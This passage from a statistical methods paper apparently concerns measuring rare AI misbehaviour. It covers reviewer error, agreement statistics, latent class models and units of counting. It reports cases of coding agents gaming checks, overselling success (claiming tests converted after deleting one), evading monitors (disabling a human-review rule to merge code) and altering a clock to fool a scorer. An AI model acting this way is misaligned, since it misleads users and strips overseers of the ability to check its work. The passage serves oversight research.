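The audit-based methods use human labels to correct a classifier's mistakes, and they assume those labels are right, but reviewers make mistakes too. Suppose reviewers catch every bad conversation in the running example but also label 1 in 500 harmless ones as bad. In a random audit of 10,000 conversations, they would label about 21 as bad, one correctly and 20 wrongly. The estimated prevalence would be 0.21%, with an exact 95% interval of about 0.13% to 0.32%. The true prevalence is 0.01%, and a larger audit would narrow the interval without correcting the error.

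Because of these false positives, the audit would estimate a prevalence of about 0.2% even if the model never misbehaved, which is twenty times the true rate in the running example. Prediction-powered inference has the same problem, because it uses the reviewers' labels to correct the classifier. Missed cases distort the estimate much less, since reviewers who overlook a fifth of the bad conversations lower it by at most a fifth.

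The size of the error also depends on which conversations reviewers read. Under the Neyman allocation described earlier, they read 7,683 unflagged conversations and would wrongly mark about 15 as misbehavior. Each counts as 129 cases, so together they add nearly 2,000 cases per million. If reviewers instead read only the 10,089 flagged conversations, they would wrongly mark about 20, and the count would be 110 instead of 90. This somewhat understates the error from reading only flagged conversations, because harmless conversations that a classifier flags tend to resemble the behavior. If reviewers wrongly marked 5% of those harmless conversations, they would report about 590 cases.

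As with a classifier, a low count limits how high the error rate can be. If reviewers condemn only one of 10,000 conversations, their error rate is almost certainly below 1 in 500, since that rate would have produced about 20 condemnations. But by the rule of three, showing in advance that their error rate is below 1 in 10,000 would again take 30,000 harmless conversations with no condemnations.

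### Why deception is harder to label than content

A reviewer can usually tell from the text alone whether a reply contains a racial slur, but whether a reply is deceptive depends on what the model believed and was trying to do. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, define strategic deception as systematically trying to cause a false belief in order to achieve some outcome. They argue that researchers don't yet have enough examples they can confidently label as deceptive or honest.

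One of the paper's examples is a model trained to summarize loan applications. Its training rewarded favoring certain nationalities, while a monitor penalized any mention of nationality. The model learned to describe disfavored applicants more critically, which the monitor didn't detect. It may have been concealing its reasons, or it may just have picked up a habit of harsher wording. Researchers can investigate by changing the prompt and observing how the model responds, but an auditor who has only one transcript can't. The paper also raises two other difficulties: a model playing a deceptive character may only be following instructions, and a prompt can change what a model believes, so a false statement may be sincere.

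Missing context adds to the problem. In *LH-Deception* (2025), which simulates long interactions, a model that read the full history found more frequent and more severe deception than one that judged single turns. But reading full histories takes a lot of work, and the study has human labels for only ten complete interactions, 155 rounds in total.

Reviewers can also miss misbehavior that takes up only a few lines of a long transcript. In one run that METR describes, an agent was supposed to speed up a program but instead altered the clock, so the scorer measured a thousandth of the real running time. A monitor built on OpenAI's o4-mini missed this and gave the run a cheating score of zero. A person skimming hours of code could easily miss it too.

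Whether an omission counts as misbehavior depends on the definition used. Smith, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Inter-Agent Influence*, tested whether AI agents could persuade, deceive or coerce each other. Their rubric for false claims counts statements that the source documents contradict, but not omissions or selective quotation of true facts. *DECOR* (2026), a method for detecting deception, treats omitting a key fact as a form of manipulation. An accurate reply that leaves out the one fact the user needed would be suspect only under *DECOR*'s definition.

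Measured rates of deception also depend on how intent is defined. In the oversight scenarios of *Inter-Agent Influence*, an instruction to deceive raised the share of runs with a false claim by 75 percentage points. The increase was 65 points when counting only runs in which the agent also admitted afterward that it had said something it believed false. In the code-review scenario, the same requirement reduced the increase from 70 points to 51.

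Whether reviewers should label an action unauthorized depends on what the user agreed to, which is often unclear. *DelegationBench* (2026) asked three people whether an AI agent should act, ask the user first, request something it needs, or refuse in 156 scenarios. One annotator thought the agent should act in 61 scenarios, and another in 76. Pairs of annotators chose the same answer only 63% to 69% of the time. Their confidence ratings didn't help identify the hard cases, because one annotator gave the maximum rating to 155 of the 156 answers.

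### Raw agreement and kappa

Researchers often measure the quality of labels by having two people label the same items. The raw agreement rate can be misleading for rare behaviors, because two reviewers who condemn almost nothing will agree almost all the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often the two reviewers would agree if each condemned conversations at random while keeping the same overall rate. If one condemns a share a of conversations and the other a share b, chance agreement is ab + (1 − a)(1 − b). Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Fleiss' kappa handles three or more reviewers. Its observed agreement is the share of reviewer pairs who agree on an item, averaged over all items. Its chance agreement is the sum of the squared overall shares of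 each label. Krippendorff's alpha is similar but also allows for missing labels.

The next table shows results for a pair of reviewers at different prevalences. Each reviewer catches 90% of true cases and wrongly flags 1 in 500 harmless conversations, and their mistakes are independent.

| Prevalence | Raw agreement | Kappa | One reviewer's condemnations that the other confirms |
|---|---|---|---|
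| 50% | 90.8% | 0.81 | 90% |
| 10% | 97.8% | 0.87 | 88% |
| 1% | 99.4% | 0.74 | 74% |
| 0.1% | 99.6% | 0.28 | 28% |
| 0.01% | 99.6% | 0.04 | 4% |

In the last row, each reviewer labels about 0.21% of conversations as misbehavior, so they would agree 99.58% of the time by chance. They agree only slightly more often than that, 99.60% of the time.

*SpecEval* (2025), which tests whether models follow their developers' published rules, found low kappa between its human raters. The researchers attribute this to most replies being compliant, so they focused on comparing kappas rather than on their absolute size. They are right that a low kappa doesn't prove the raters were careless, but it can still reflect unreliable labels. In the last row of the table, where kappa is 0.04, about 96% of each reviewer's condemnations are wrong. The last column is probably the easiest figure for readers to interpret,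 but few studies report it.

### How well people and models agree in practice

Several other studies report agreement on labels for AI behavior. *Four Bridges* (2026) had three people classify how honestly an informed agent behaved in a game with other agents. In *Lies We Can See* (2026), people inferred an imposter's intentions from a game's log. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) compared one person's labels with those of several models on whether an agent admitted or concealed its cheating in its reasoning. *Reward Hacking Challenges Oversight of Autonomous Research Agents* (Huang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) used panels of three language models to decide whether research agents had earned their scores or gamed them.

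| Study | Who labeled | Items | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smith, Guo and colleagues | People | 53 transcripts | 68% (κ 0.27) and 76% (κ 0.14) in two comparisons |
| *DelegationBench* | People | 156 scenarios | 63% to 69% (κ 0.41 to 0.48) |
| *Four Bridges* | People | 24 runs | α 0.71 |
| *Lies We Can See* | People | 48 game logs | κ 0.79 |
| *DECOR* | People | 600 scenarios | κ 0.84 for replies, 0.87 for reasoning |
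| *LH-Deception* | People and a model | 155 rounds | κ 0.73 |
| *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy* | One person and GPT-5.5 | 150 cheating runs | 87% (κ 0.70) |
| Huang and colleagues | Models only | 419 and 594 runs | Fleiss' κ 0.82 and 0.76 |

In the first row, the comparison with higher raw agreement has the lower kappa. Agreement also varies by subject. The two experts in the *DECOR* study had a kappa of only 0.55 for replies about education.

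We can learn little from even the best figures here about a behavior that occurs once in 10,000 conversations. Suppose half the scenarios in a set are deceptive, and two reviewers err independently and are equally likely to err in either direction. A kappa of 0.84 then means that each mislabels about 4% of items. At that error rate on live traffic, the floor would be 4%, or 400 times the prevalence in the running example. Most live conversations are much easier to clear than a test scenario, so the real floor is probably far lower, but we can't tell from these studies how much lower.

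High agreement between a model and a human reviewer doesn't guarantee that they will report similar rates. GPT-5.5 labeled 35.4% of cheating runs as deceptive, while a human reviewer who agreed with it 87% of the time labeled 24.0% of a random sample of those runs as deceptive.

MALT, the collection of agent logs that Hall and Thompson used to test AI auditors, has some of the most thorough human labeling. Contractors and METR staff reviewed 2,690 runs and found 1,014 benign and 1,676 with some behavior of interest. METR had prompted the model to misbehave in 1,505 of the latter, leaving 171 unprompted cases. METR didn't report how often two reviewers agreed, and it says that whether a model attempted a behavior can be "ambiguous or up to interpretation." For example, one label covers models that give up early. A model that stops after using half its budget may be underperforming on purpose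 or may just be stuck, and METR warns that such labels aren't necessarily evidence of sandbagging.

Another 8,229 MALT runs are presumed benign, but nobody checked them thoroughly. Based on the reviewed runs, METR expects about 6% of these labels to be wrong. That would be roughly 490 runs, nearly three times the number of confirmed natural cases. A perfect monitor would flag those runs and appear to have a 6% false-positive rate, so METR tests its monitors only on the reviewed runs.

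The figures from Huang and colleagues look better than most of the human ones, but they measure agreement between models. Two panels of models reviewed the 677 attempts in which agents had permission to cheat. One panel saw the code, the agent's account of how it cheated and the results of a hidden rerun, and confirmed 505 attempts as cheating. The other saw only the code and the score, and missed 33 of the 505, or 6.5%. The first panel was unanimous on 97.4% of the cases it confirmed, but that figure excludes the cases it rejected, and Huang and colleagues couldn't calculate the panel's reliability across all attempts.

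Any cheating that both panels missed would be absent from both the 33 and the 505. With m such cases, and assuming the 505 are correct, the true miss rate would be (33 + m) / (505 + m). Fifty shared misses would raise the rate from 6.5% to 15%. The code-and-score panel flagged none of the 102 submissions that the researchers considered honest, but the 95% interval for its false-positive rate extends to 3.6%.

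### Treating no labeler as a gold standard

One response is to use a latent class model, which treats the true status of each conversation as unknown and estimates it together with every labeler's error rates. The labelers can be people, models or a mixture.

Dawid and Skene published the best-known version in 1979. The usual procedure starts with a rough guess at the true labels, such as the majority vote, and estimates each labeler's sensitivity and false-positive rate as if that guess were right. It then uses those rates to recalculate the probability that each conversation is bad, giving more weight to labelers who seem more accurate. It repeats these steps until the numbers stop changing.

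Measuring reviewers' errors without knowing the right answers requires labels that contain enough information to determine all the unknowns. Two reviewers can produce four patterns: both flag misbehavior, only the first does, only the second does, or neither does. The shares of these patterns add up to 100%, so they provide only three independent numbers. There are five unknowns (the prevalence, two sensitivities and two false-positive rates), so many different answers fit equally well. A third reviewer raises the number of patterns to eight, which provides seven independent numbers for seven unknowns.

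Hui and Walter (1980) took another approach, applying the same two tests to two populations with different prevalences. The two populations supply six numbers, three each, to estimate six unknowns, which are two prevalences and four error rates. A developer could use flagged and unflagged conversations as the two populations. But the method requires reviewers to have the same error rates in both, and they probably mislabel harmless conversations as misbehavior more often when those conversations look suspicious enough for a classifier to flag. The estimate would then include the extra false positives as true cases.

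Labelers must also be better than chance. Otherwise, the data fit equally well with "bad" and "harmless" swapped, and a prevalence of 30% can't be distinguished from one of 70%.

When a behavior is rare, a model can have enough equations to estimate each reviewer's sensitivity but not enough data. If three people each read the same 10,000 random conversations from the running example, they should expect to see only one bad conversation, which is too few to estimate three sensitivities.

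### When labelers make the same mistakes

The standard versions of these models assume that labelers err independently, given a conversation's true status. Under that assumption, if two reviewers each wrongly flag 1 in 500 harmless conversations, counting only the conversations that both flag would lower the false-positive floor from 2,000 per million to 4.

But reviewers read the same text with the same rubric, and some harmless conversations look bad to everyone. If their labels on harmless conversations have a correlation of ρ and each has a false-positive rate of f, the share that both condemn is

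f² + ρ × f × (1 − f)

With f at 0.2%, a correlation of only 0.05 raises the number of cases that both reviewers wrongly condemn from 4 to about 104 per million, as many as there are true cases. A correlation of 0.2 raises it to about 400. A latent class model that assumes the reviewers' errors are independent counts these as true cases, so it overestimates the prevalence and underestimates the reviewers' error rates.

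Correlations of this size are common among language models. Ten model judges in *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) had an average error correlation of 0.21, so their combined verdicts were only as informative as those of 3.5 independent judges. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.39. All nine of its judges were wrong on 51 of about 1,000 items, when independent errors would have produced less than one such item. Human reviewers may differ more from each other than these models do, but a shared misreading of the rubric would also correlate their errors.

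Asking one model repeatedly is even worse. In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, Zhang and Martinez (2025) collected 52,500 judgments from seven open-weight models, ten per item. The models checked whether an answer matched a reference, and human labels served as the truth. On the balanced half of the benchmark, ten judgments were equivalent to between 1.07 and 1.81 independent ones. A latent class model that assumed independence underestimated the total error rate in all 42 settings, and its 95% intervals for the false-positive rate never contained the value from the human labels. Correlated judgments are often unanimous, which would imply an almost perfect judge if they were independent.

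Zhang and Martinez propose a beta-binomial model instead. Each item has its own probability of being judged positive, drawn from a distribution around the average for its class (bad or harmless). The model adds one parameter for how closely repeated judgments of the same item agree. On the balanced items, its intervals for the prevalence and the false-positive rate contained the human-label values about 90% of the time.

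The extra parameter makes the model harder to identify. With four judgments per item, a prevalence of 50% and one of 25% can produce exactly the same data, given suitable error rates and correlation, so we couldn't tell which was right however much traffic we had. Five judgments per item are enough to identify the model in almost all cases, but no number is enough if repeated judgments always match.

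They also compared the model with prediction-powered inference in simulations with 500 items, ten judgments per item, a correlation of 0.5 and human labels on a random 50 items. The true prevalence was 30%. These are the typical errors (root mean squared) in percentage points, where J is the judge's sensitivity minus its false-positive rate:

| Method | Good judge, J = 0.75 | Weak judge, J = 0.20 | Worse than chance, J = −0.30 |
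|---|---|---|---|
| Beta-binomial model with the 50 labels | 3.7 | 6.4 | 5.9 |
| Prediction-powered inference | 4.8 | 8.9 | 10.8 |
| The 50 labels alone | 6.8 | 6.5 | 6.3 |
| Beta-binomial model without labels | 8.3 | 31.8 | 37.5 |

The beta-binomial model with labels beats prediction-powered inference in all three settings, but the simulated data followed that model's assumptions. The comparison also used the basic prediction-powered estimator rather than PPI++, which would probably do about as well as an estimate from the labels alone when the judge is poor.

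Prevalence matters more here. At 30%, a random sample of 50 items would include about 15 true cases. At 0.01%, only one such sample in 200 would include any, so the model could learn almost nothing about true cases from the labels. Zhang and Martinez recommend prediction-powered inference when the goal is only to estimate a population rate and a random labeled sample is available, because it needs fewer assumptions. They treat human labels as the truth throughout, although they found some hard to adjudicate.

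### Measuring the verdict of a stated procedure

Defenders of audits can reply that a behavior like deception may have no hidden truth for a model to recover. They would instead define the target as the share of conversations that reviewers following a stated procedure would judge bad. The procedure includes the rubric, how much context reviewers see, who they are and how they settle disagreements. A random audit then gives an unbiased estimate of that share by definition, without assuming independent errors. Huang and colleagues take this position when they call their panel's verdict an "operational reference standard" rather than validated ground truth.

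This is useful only if the procedure is better than one careless reading. The obvious improvement is double reading, in which two people label every conversation separately and a third decides when they disagree. If reviewers make mistakes independently and at the error rates used above, double reading catches 97% of true cases and mislabels 12 harmless conversations per million. It also doubles the reading, which adds 500 hours to an audit of 10,000 conversations, and leaves about 40 disagreements for the third person to settle.

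A quicker option is to have a second reviewer reread only the conversations that the first judged to be misbehavior. In the running example, that is about 21 conversations, or an hour's work. The second reviewer shouldn't know about the first one's judgments, so the developer could mix in 79 conversations that the first reviewer cleared, and the whole batch would take five hours. If a conversation counts only when both reviewers judge it to be misbehavior, the procedure catches 81% of true cases and wrongly counts only 4 harmless conversations per million. For rare behaviors this seems much the better choice, since missing a fifth of the cases matters far less than having an estimate that can't fall below twenty times the true rate.

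Neither option removes mistakes that reviewers share, but blind seeding can reveal them. The developer adds conversations with known answers to the queue without telling the reviewers, then checks their labels. For some behaviors, records can supply the answer. For example, a tool log shows whether a model ran a search it claimed to have run. No such record exists for concealed motives, so developers have to use prompted or invented cases, which METR warns are often more obvious than natural ones.

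Seeding also changes what reviewers expect. People miss more targets when targets are rare, as in the image-search experiments described earlier, so a queue with many seeded cases may make reviewers more alert than usual. Keeping the share of seeded cases constant throughout the audit would at least make the measured sensitivity apply to the audit. Seeding is less useful for measuring how often reviewers wrongly flag harmless cases, because showing that this rate is very low would take tens of thousands of harmless seeds.

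These choices support different claims:

| Choice | What the developer can claim | What the claim depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Treat one reading as the truth | This share of conversations is deceptive | Reviewers wrongly condemn far fewer conversations than the share reported |
| Latent class model | This share is deceptive, after allowing for labelers' errors | The model describes how their errors are related, and the sample has enough true cases |
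| Stated procedure | Our procedure would judge this share deceptive | Random sampling and consistent use of the procedure |
| Stated procedure with seeding | The same, and our procedure catches this share of cases like the seeded ones | The seeded cases resemble natural ones |

For a behavior as rare as the one in the running example, a claim about what a stated review procedure would find is the easiest to defend, because the audit contains too few true cases to check a latent class model's assumptions. A latent class model can still show how much the estimate would change if reviewers' errors were more correlated than the developer assumes. The narrower claim makes rates harder to compare across developers. If one developer's rubric counts omissions as deception and another's doesn't, their published rates measure different things, even if both audits are flawless.

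## Counting by turn, conversation, session or user

Two developers can use the same rubric, agree on every label and still publish very different rates, because one counts bad turns and the other counts bad conversations. A turn is one user message and everything the model does in response to it. Suppose a log covers 10,000 users with ten conversations each, every conversation has 20 turns, and 1,000 of the two million turns contain misbehavior. That is 50 bad turns per 100,000. The other rates depend on where the bad turns fall:

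| Where the 1,000 bad turns fall | Turns | Conversations | Users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scattered independently | 0.05% | 1.0% | 9.5% |
| In bursts of five, each with a different user | 0.05% | 0.2% | 2% |
| Filling 50 conversations, each with a different user | 0.05% | 0.05% | 0.5% |
| Filling every conversation of five users | 0.05% | 0.05% | 0.05% |

The turn rate is the same in every row, but the conversation rate varies 20-fold and the user rate 190-fold.

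### Converting between units

Let r be the share of turns that are bad, m the number of turns per conversation, and b the average number of bad turns in a conversation that has any. Then

share of conversations that are bad = r × m / b

An affected conversation has between 1 and m bad turns, so the conversation rate must lie between r and r × m, which is 0.05% to 1% in the example. If bad turns are independent, the rate is 1 − (1 − r)^m, or 0.995%, slightly below the upper limit because a few conversations have two bad turns by chance. The user rate is r × m / b, where m is now the number of turns per user and b is the number of bad turns per affected user.

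When conversations differ in length, m is the average length, and the share of bad conversations can fall below r because the bad turns may all be in the longest conversations. If the 1,000 bad turns filled five conversations of 200 turns each, and the average length was still 20 turns, only 0.005% of conversations would be bad.

Converting a turn rate into a conversation rate requires knowing b, and a sample of single turns provides almost no information about b. Readers therefore can't work out from OpenAI's rates per 100,000 replies what share of conversations or users the misbehavior affected. To find out, a developer has to label whole conversations, at least for a subsample.

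OpenAI did publish rates in two units in its October 2025 work on sensitive conversations, which counts users' states rather than model misbehavior:

| Signs of | Users active in a week | Messages | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 7 |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% | 3 |
| Emotional reliance on ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% | 5 |

If both columns cover the same period, the ratio equals the messages sent by an average user divided by the flagged messages of an average affected user. Suppose the average user sent 70 messages a week. Users with signs of psychosis or mania would then average about ten flagged messages. If those messages were instead scattered at random across users, about 0.7% of users would have at least one, ten times the published rate. The ratios are rough, since rounding alone could put the first anywhere from about 4 to 15. The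 second row also uses two definitions, because its user figure covers only explicit signs of planning or intent, while its message figure includes implicit signs and suicidal thoughts.

A user rate also depends on the period it covers. If a different 0.07% of users showed these signs every week, about 3.6% would show them at some point in a year. If the same users showed them every week, the yearly figure would still be 0.07%.

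### Choosing a unit

Turns are usually the best unit for comparing models, since a model doesn't look worse just because people talk to it for longer. But the amount of work in a turn varies, especially for agents. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) covers almost 18,000 sessions between developers and coding agents, with about nine tool calls for every user prompt. The median turn with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, took about 20 seconds, but one in a thousand took 55 minutes or more. An agent that does more work before handing control back has more chances to misbehave in each turn.

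Conversations or sessions are better for questions about tasks, such as how often an agent misleads someone during a task. Some misbehavior is visible only across several turns. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) had GPT-5.4 read each session as a whole, because a developer's complaint in turn 8 may make sense only given an instruction in turn 3. In 20,574 sessions, it found 16,118 breakdowns that led the developer to correct the agent or push back.

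The choice of unit changes one of the study's main comparisons, between agents built into code editors and agents that developers run from the command line. Editor agents had 0.132 breakdowns per turn and command-line agents had 0.051, a ratio of 2.6. But command-line sessions are longer, with a median of five user messages instead of three. The published figures by type imply about 0.85 breakdowns per editor session and 0.68 per command-line session, a ratio of about 1.3.

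Users are the natural unit for measuring how many people a behavior reached. Counting them requires linking each person's conversations, which privacy rules may not allow. Averages also need care. Suppose one heavy user has 1,000 turns, 50 of them bad, and nine light users have ten harmless turns each. Then 4.6% of turns are bad, the average of the users' rates is 0.5%, and 10% of users are affected. Deng, Knoblich and Lu (2018), in *Applying the Delta Method in Metric Analytics*, warn that some standard statistical models estimate an average that weights every user equally, when analysts usually want the average over all events.

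For behaviors that can arise only in some tasks, the most informative denominator may be the number of opportunities. A model can't lie about a tool's output if it never uses a tool. Suppose an old model uses tools in 10% of its replies and lies about them in 1% of those, while a new model uses tools in 40% and lies in 0.5%. The rate per 100,000 replies doubles from 100 to 200, even though the new model is half as likely to lie when it uses a tool. The rate per opportunity better describes the model's tendency to lie, while the rate per reply describes how often users encounter lies. A developer should publish both, especially if the model itself decides how often to use tools. Counting opportunities takes another classifier, which will also make mistakes, though tool logs can identify some opportunities exactly.

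### Longer sessions and accumulating false alarms

If a model's turn rate stays the same but its sessions get longer, its session rate rises. The next table assumes 50 bad turns per 100,000 and a classifier that wrongly flags 10 harmless turns per 100,000, with both scattered independently:

| Turns per session | Sessions with a bad turn | Sessions with a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1.0% | 0.2% |
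| 100 | 4.9% | 1.0% |
| 200 | 9.5% | 2.0% |
| 1,000 | 39% | 9.5% |

A product change that lets sessions run for 100 turns instead of 20 would make the session rate almost five times as high without any change in the model. To separate the effect of session length from changes in the model's behavior, a developer can compare sessions of similar length or report the turn rate alongside the session rate.

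False alarms accumulate in the same way if one flagged turn is enough to flag a session. If the running example's 1% false-positive rate applied to each turn, 18% of harmless 20-turn conversations would get at least one false alarm.

Precision can also be much lower per conversation than per turn. In the log at the start of this section, suppose the bad turns fill 50 conversations, and a classifier catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 10 harmless turns per 100,000. It flags 900 bad turns and about 200 harmless ones, so its precision per turn is 82%. But the 900 correct flags are all in those 50 conversations, while the false alarms are spread across about 200 others, so only 20% of the flagged conversations are bad.

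Sensitivity, by contrast, is higher for conversations than for turns, because a classifier has 20 chances to flag a 20-turn conversation in which every turn is bad. Error rates measured on turns are therefore wrong for conversations, and a developer correcting a conversation rate has to measure the classifier's errors on conversations. Running the classifier once on each whole conversation keeps false positives from accumulating across turns, but monitors tend to miss more in long transcripts.

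### Transluce's study of coding sessions

*Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) reports a study by Transluce, a nonprofit AI research lab, of about 8,600 real coding sessions. Some sessions came from SWE-chat and the rest from Transluce's own use of coding agents. The study covered two behaviors, overselling and monitor evasion. Overselling means giving the user a misleading picture of success. For example, one agent said it had converted a set of tests after deleting one it couldn't convert. Monitor evasion means weakening a check on the agent's own work without the user's permission. In one case, an agent turned off the rule requiring human review, merged its code and then turned the rule back on.

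The judge, Claude Opus 5, read each session and answered three yes-or-no questions: whether the behavior was present, whether that was a "tough call", and whether the case was severe. A severe case had to be flagrant or have serious consequences, such as putting unreviewed code into production. To develop the rubrics, the team ran them on 100 random sessions, checked cases the judge had called severe, and compared its verdicts with a small hand-labeled set. For each severe case, a second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, then made the strongest argument that the behavior was absent and decided whether to overturn the verdict. The team reviewed the disagreements and revised the rubrics again.

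| Sessions | Behavior | Any case | Severe case |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-chat | Monitor evasion | 14.7% | 1.9% |
| SWE-chat | Overselling | 34.7% | 1.8% |
| Transluce's own | Monitor evasion | 0.7% | 0.0% |
| Transluce's own | Overselling | 5.7% | 0.1% |

Applying the severity threshold lowers the SWE-chat rates by factors of about 8 and 19. The skeptic could only remove severe cases, and the judge's rubrics classed unclear cases as not severe. Both choices reduce false alarms but make it more likely that the severe rates are too low. Zhang doesn't report how often the judge missed severe cases.

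The judge marked a case as a tough call if repeated judgments would split about evenly. The label applies only to whether the behavior occurred, not to its severity. A developer can easily show how much a rate depends on borderline cases by publishing it with and without the tough calls. The published results don't give the share of tough calls, so readers can't make this comparison for the 14.7% and 34.7% rates.

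These rates are the share of sessions with at least one bad act. The rubrics require the judge to assess each session at its worst point, so a bad act counts even if the agent later corrects it. Longer sessions therefore have more chances to count as bad.

The denominator can also be limited to sessions where the misbehavior was possible. Many coding sessions have no review step or other check, so monitor evasion is impossible in them. If only half of the SWE-chat sessions had such a check, the severe rate among those would be 3.8%. The judge's first step is to list any checks that apply, so adding a yes-or-no field to its output would make it possible to count the sessions that had one.

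One user accounted for about half of the severe evasion cases. A chart in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* shows 41 cases from that user, six each from two others, and one or two each from another 18. These add up to 76, but a severe rate of 1.9% across 4,990 sessions implies about 95, so the user's share is between 43% and 54%. Without those 41 cases, the severe rate would be about 1.1%. Zhang suggests that this user may have had so many cases because their sessions had explicit code review rules, which gave the agent more to evade.

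Counting by user gives a quite different rate. The chart shows 21 users with at least one severe case. The first release of SWE-chat covered 205 repositories (code projects), so if it had about as many users, roughly 10% of them were affected.

The dataset has other imbalances. It includes only developers who chose to publish their logs, and Baumann and colleagues note that about 16% of sessions in the current version come from the repository of Entire.io, the company that makes the logging tool. Sessions may also be missing if the developer discarded all of the agent's work, which probably excludes some of the worst failures. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) narrowed the first release to 716 sessions and found that a random sample of 100 would include about 31 from the Entire.io repository. It instead took sessions from each repository in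 turn, up to four from each, and the resulting sample covered 41 repositories. This method works well for variety but gives small projects extra weight, so a researcher would need inverse-probability weights to estimate a per-session rate from the sample.

### When cases come from the same few users

A count dominated by one user is also less certain than it looks. Standard confidence intervals treat every observation as independent, but turns in the same conversation tend to be alike, and so do conversations with the same user. Survey statisticians measure the effect with the design effect, which *GYROval* (2026) attributes to the statistician Leslie Kish:

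design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

Here m is the number of observations in each group, or cluster, and ρ is the correlation between observations in the same cluster. The true variance is the usual variance multiplied by the design effect. Every observation counts in full if ρ is 0, but if ρ is 1, the observations in a cluster are identical and together count as one.

Suppose reviewers label all 20 turns in each of 100 conversations, and ρ is 0.2. The design effect is 1 + 19 × 0.2 = 4.8, so the 2,000 turns are only as informative as about 417 independent turns. The margin of error is 2.2 times as wide as the standard formula gives.

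For rare behaviors in clusters of equal size, the design effect is close to b, the average number of bad turns per affected conversation in the conversion formula, provided affected conversations have similar numbers of bad turns. If the 1,000 bad turns in the earlier log are scattered, the turn rate has a margin of about 6%. If they are all in 50 conversations, the margin is about 28%, because the log contains only 50 independent events. In the running example, 100 bad conversations give a margin of about 20% if they come from 100 different users, and about 62% if they come from ten users with ten each.

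When clusters have very different numbers of cases, a rough design effect is the sum of the squared counts divided by the sum of the counts, so the largest clusters matter most. For severe monitor evasion in SWE-chat, this is between 19 and 24, depending on whether the cases missing from the chart are treated as coming from separate users or left out. The estimated rate is 1.9%, with a margin of plus or minus 0.4 percentage points if sessions are treated as independent and about 1.7 points if users are. The calculation is approximate because it ignores how many sessions each user contributed, but the 95 cases seem to be about as informative as five independent ones.

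Tang and colleagues found evidence of clustering for more common problems. When one session in a repository had a breakdown, the next had one 51.9% of the time, compared with 33.6% otherwise. That implies a correlation of about 0.18 between neighboring sessions. The average repository had 12.6 sessions. If all sessions in a repository were this closely correlated, the design effect would be about 3, and the 20,574 sessions would be equivalent to about 6,600 independent ones.

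If reviewers draw 10,000 single conversations at random from a log with millions of users, few will share a user, and the ordinary interval is fine without this adjustment. The adjustment matters when the sample contains whole conversations or many sessions per user, or when a developer wants to generalize from the users in one log to other users. For example, the 1.9% has no sampling error as a description of the 4,990 SWE-chat sessions, but it has a great deal as an estimate for coding agents in general.

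### Calculating the interval

The formula above assumes clusters of equal size, which Deng and colleagues call unrealistic for online data. When a developer samples users but reports a rate per turn, the number of turns is random too. *Towards Optimal Variance Reduction in Online Controlled Experiments* (2021) calls this a ratio metric. *Flexible Online Repeated Measures Experiment* (2015) treats clicks per page the same way, as clicks per user divided by pages per user. If user i has xᵢ turns, of which yᵢ are bad, the rate r is the sum of the yᵢ divided by the sum of the xᵢ, and its standard error is approximately

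√(sum of (yᵢ − r × xᵢ)²) / (sum of xᵢ)

Each term in parentheses is a user's number of bad turns minus the number expected for that many turns at the average rate. Deng and colleagues derive the general form with the delta method, which replaces the ratio with a straight-line approximation.

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends an equivalent formula for AI benchmarks whose questions come in groups. On a reading test with several questions about each passage, the correct standard error was 3.05 times the usual one. On a mathematics test that repeats each question in several languages, the ratio was 1.88.

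Resampling gives an interval without the formula. The analyst draws users at random with replacement, keeps all of each user's turns together, recalculates the rate, and repeats this perhaps 1,000 times. The middle 95% of these rates is the interval. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing language models, resamples whole clusters this way.

Resampling single turns instead would break up the clusters and give an interval that is too narrow. Bakshy and Eckles (2013), in *Uncertainty in Online Experiments with Dependent Data*, tested this at Facebook by comparing randomly chosen groups of users who had all received the same treatment. Any significant difference between the groups was therefore a false alarm, which should happen 5% of the time. With two weeks of search data, resampling single observations gave false alarms nearly 50% of the time. The problem grew as each user contributed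 more observations over time. Resampling users kept the false-alarm rate close to 5%.

Cases sometimes share a scaffold (the software and instructions around the model) as well as a user. Many of the severe evasion cases in SWE-chat involved the same scaffold, which told the agent to coordinate other agents rather than write code itself. Bakshy and Eckles also tested a method that resamples along two dimensions at once, which here could be users and scaffolds. Its intervals are sometimes slightly wider than necessary, but it is safer when both dimensions could matter.

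None of these methods works well with few clusters. *GYROval* gives about 50 clusters as the usual minimum for clustered standard errors, which tend to be too small with fewer. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) warns that clustered standard errors can fail in small samples and instead uses a Bayesian model in which each cluster has its own rate. For rare misbehavior, even thousands of users may not be enough if only a handful are affected. Resampling the SWE-chat users would leave out the one with 41 severe cases about 37% of the time, giving a rate near 1.1%. It would include that user at least twice about 26% of the time, giving 2.7% or higher. When so few users are affected, a developer should publish their number and the largest user's share of cases alongside any interval.

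## Detecting a change after a model update

When developers replace one model with another, they usually want to know whether a behavior has become more or less common. Estimating the change takes more data than estimating one rate to a similar precision, because both models' estimated rates are subject to sampling error.

### How many conversations a comparison takes

Suppose the old model misbehaves in 10 of every 100,000 conversations, as in the running example, and the new one in 20. The developer draws n random conversations from each and tests for a difference at 5% significance, so if nothing changed there is a 5% chance of a false alarm. The developer also wants 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the doubling. The required sample is

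n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

where 1.96 and 0.84 are the bell-curve values for 5% significance and 80% power. With perfect labels, this is 7.85 × 0.0003 / 0.0001², or about 235,000 conversations per model.

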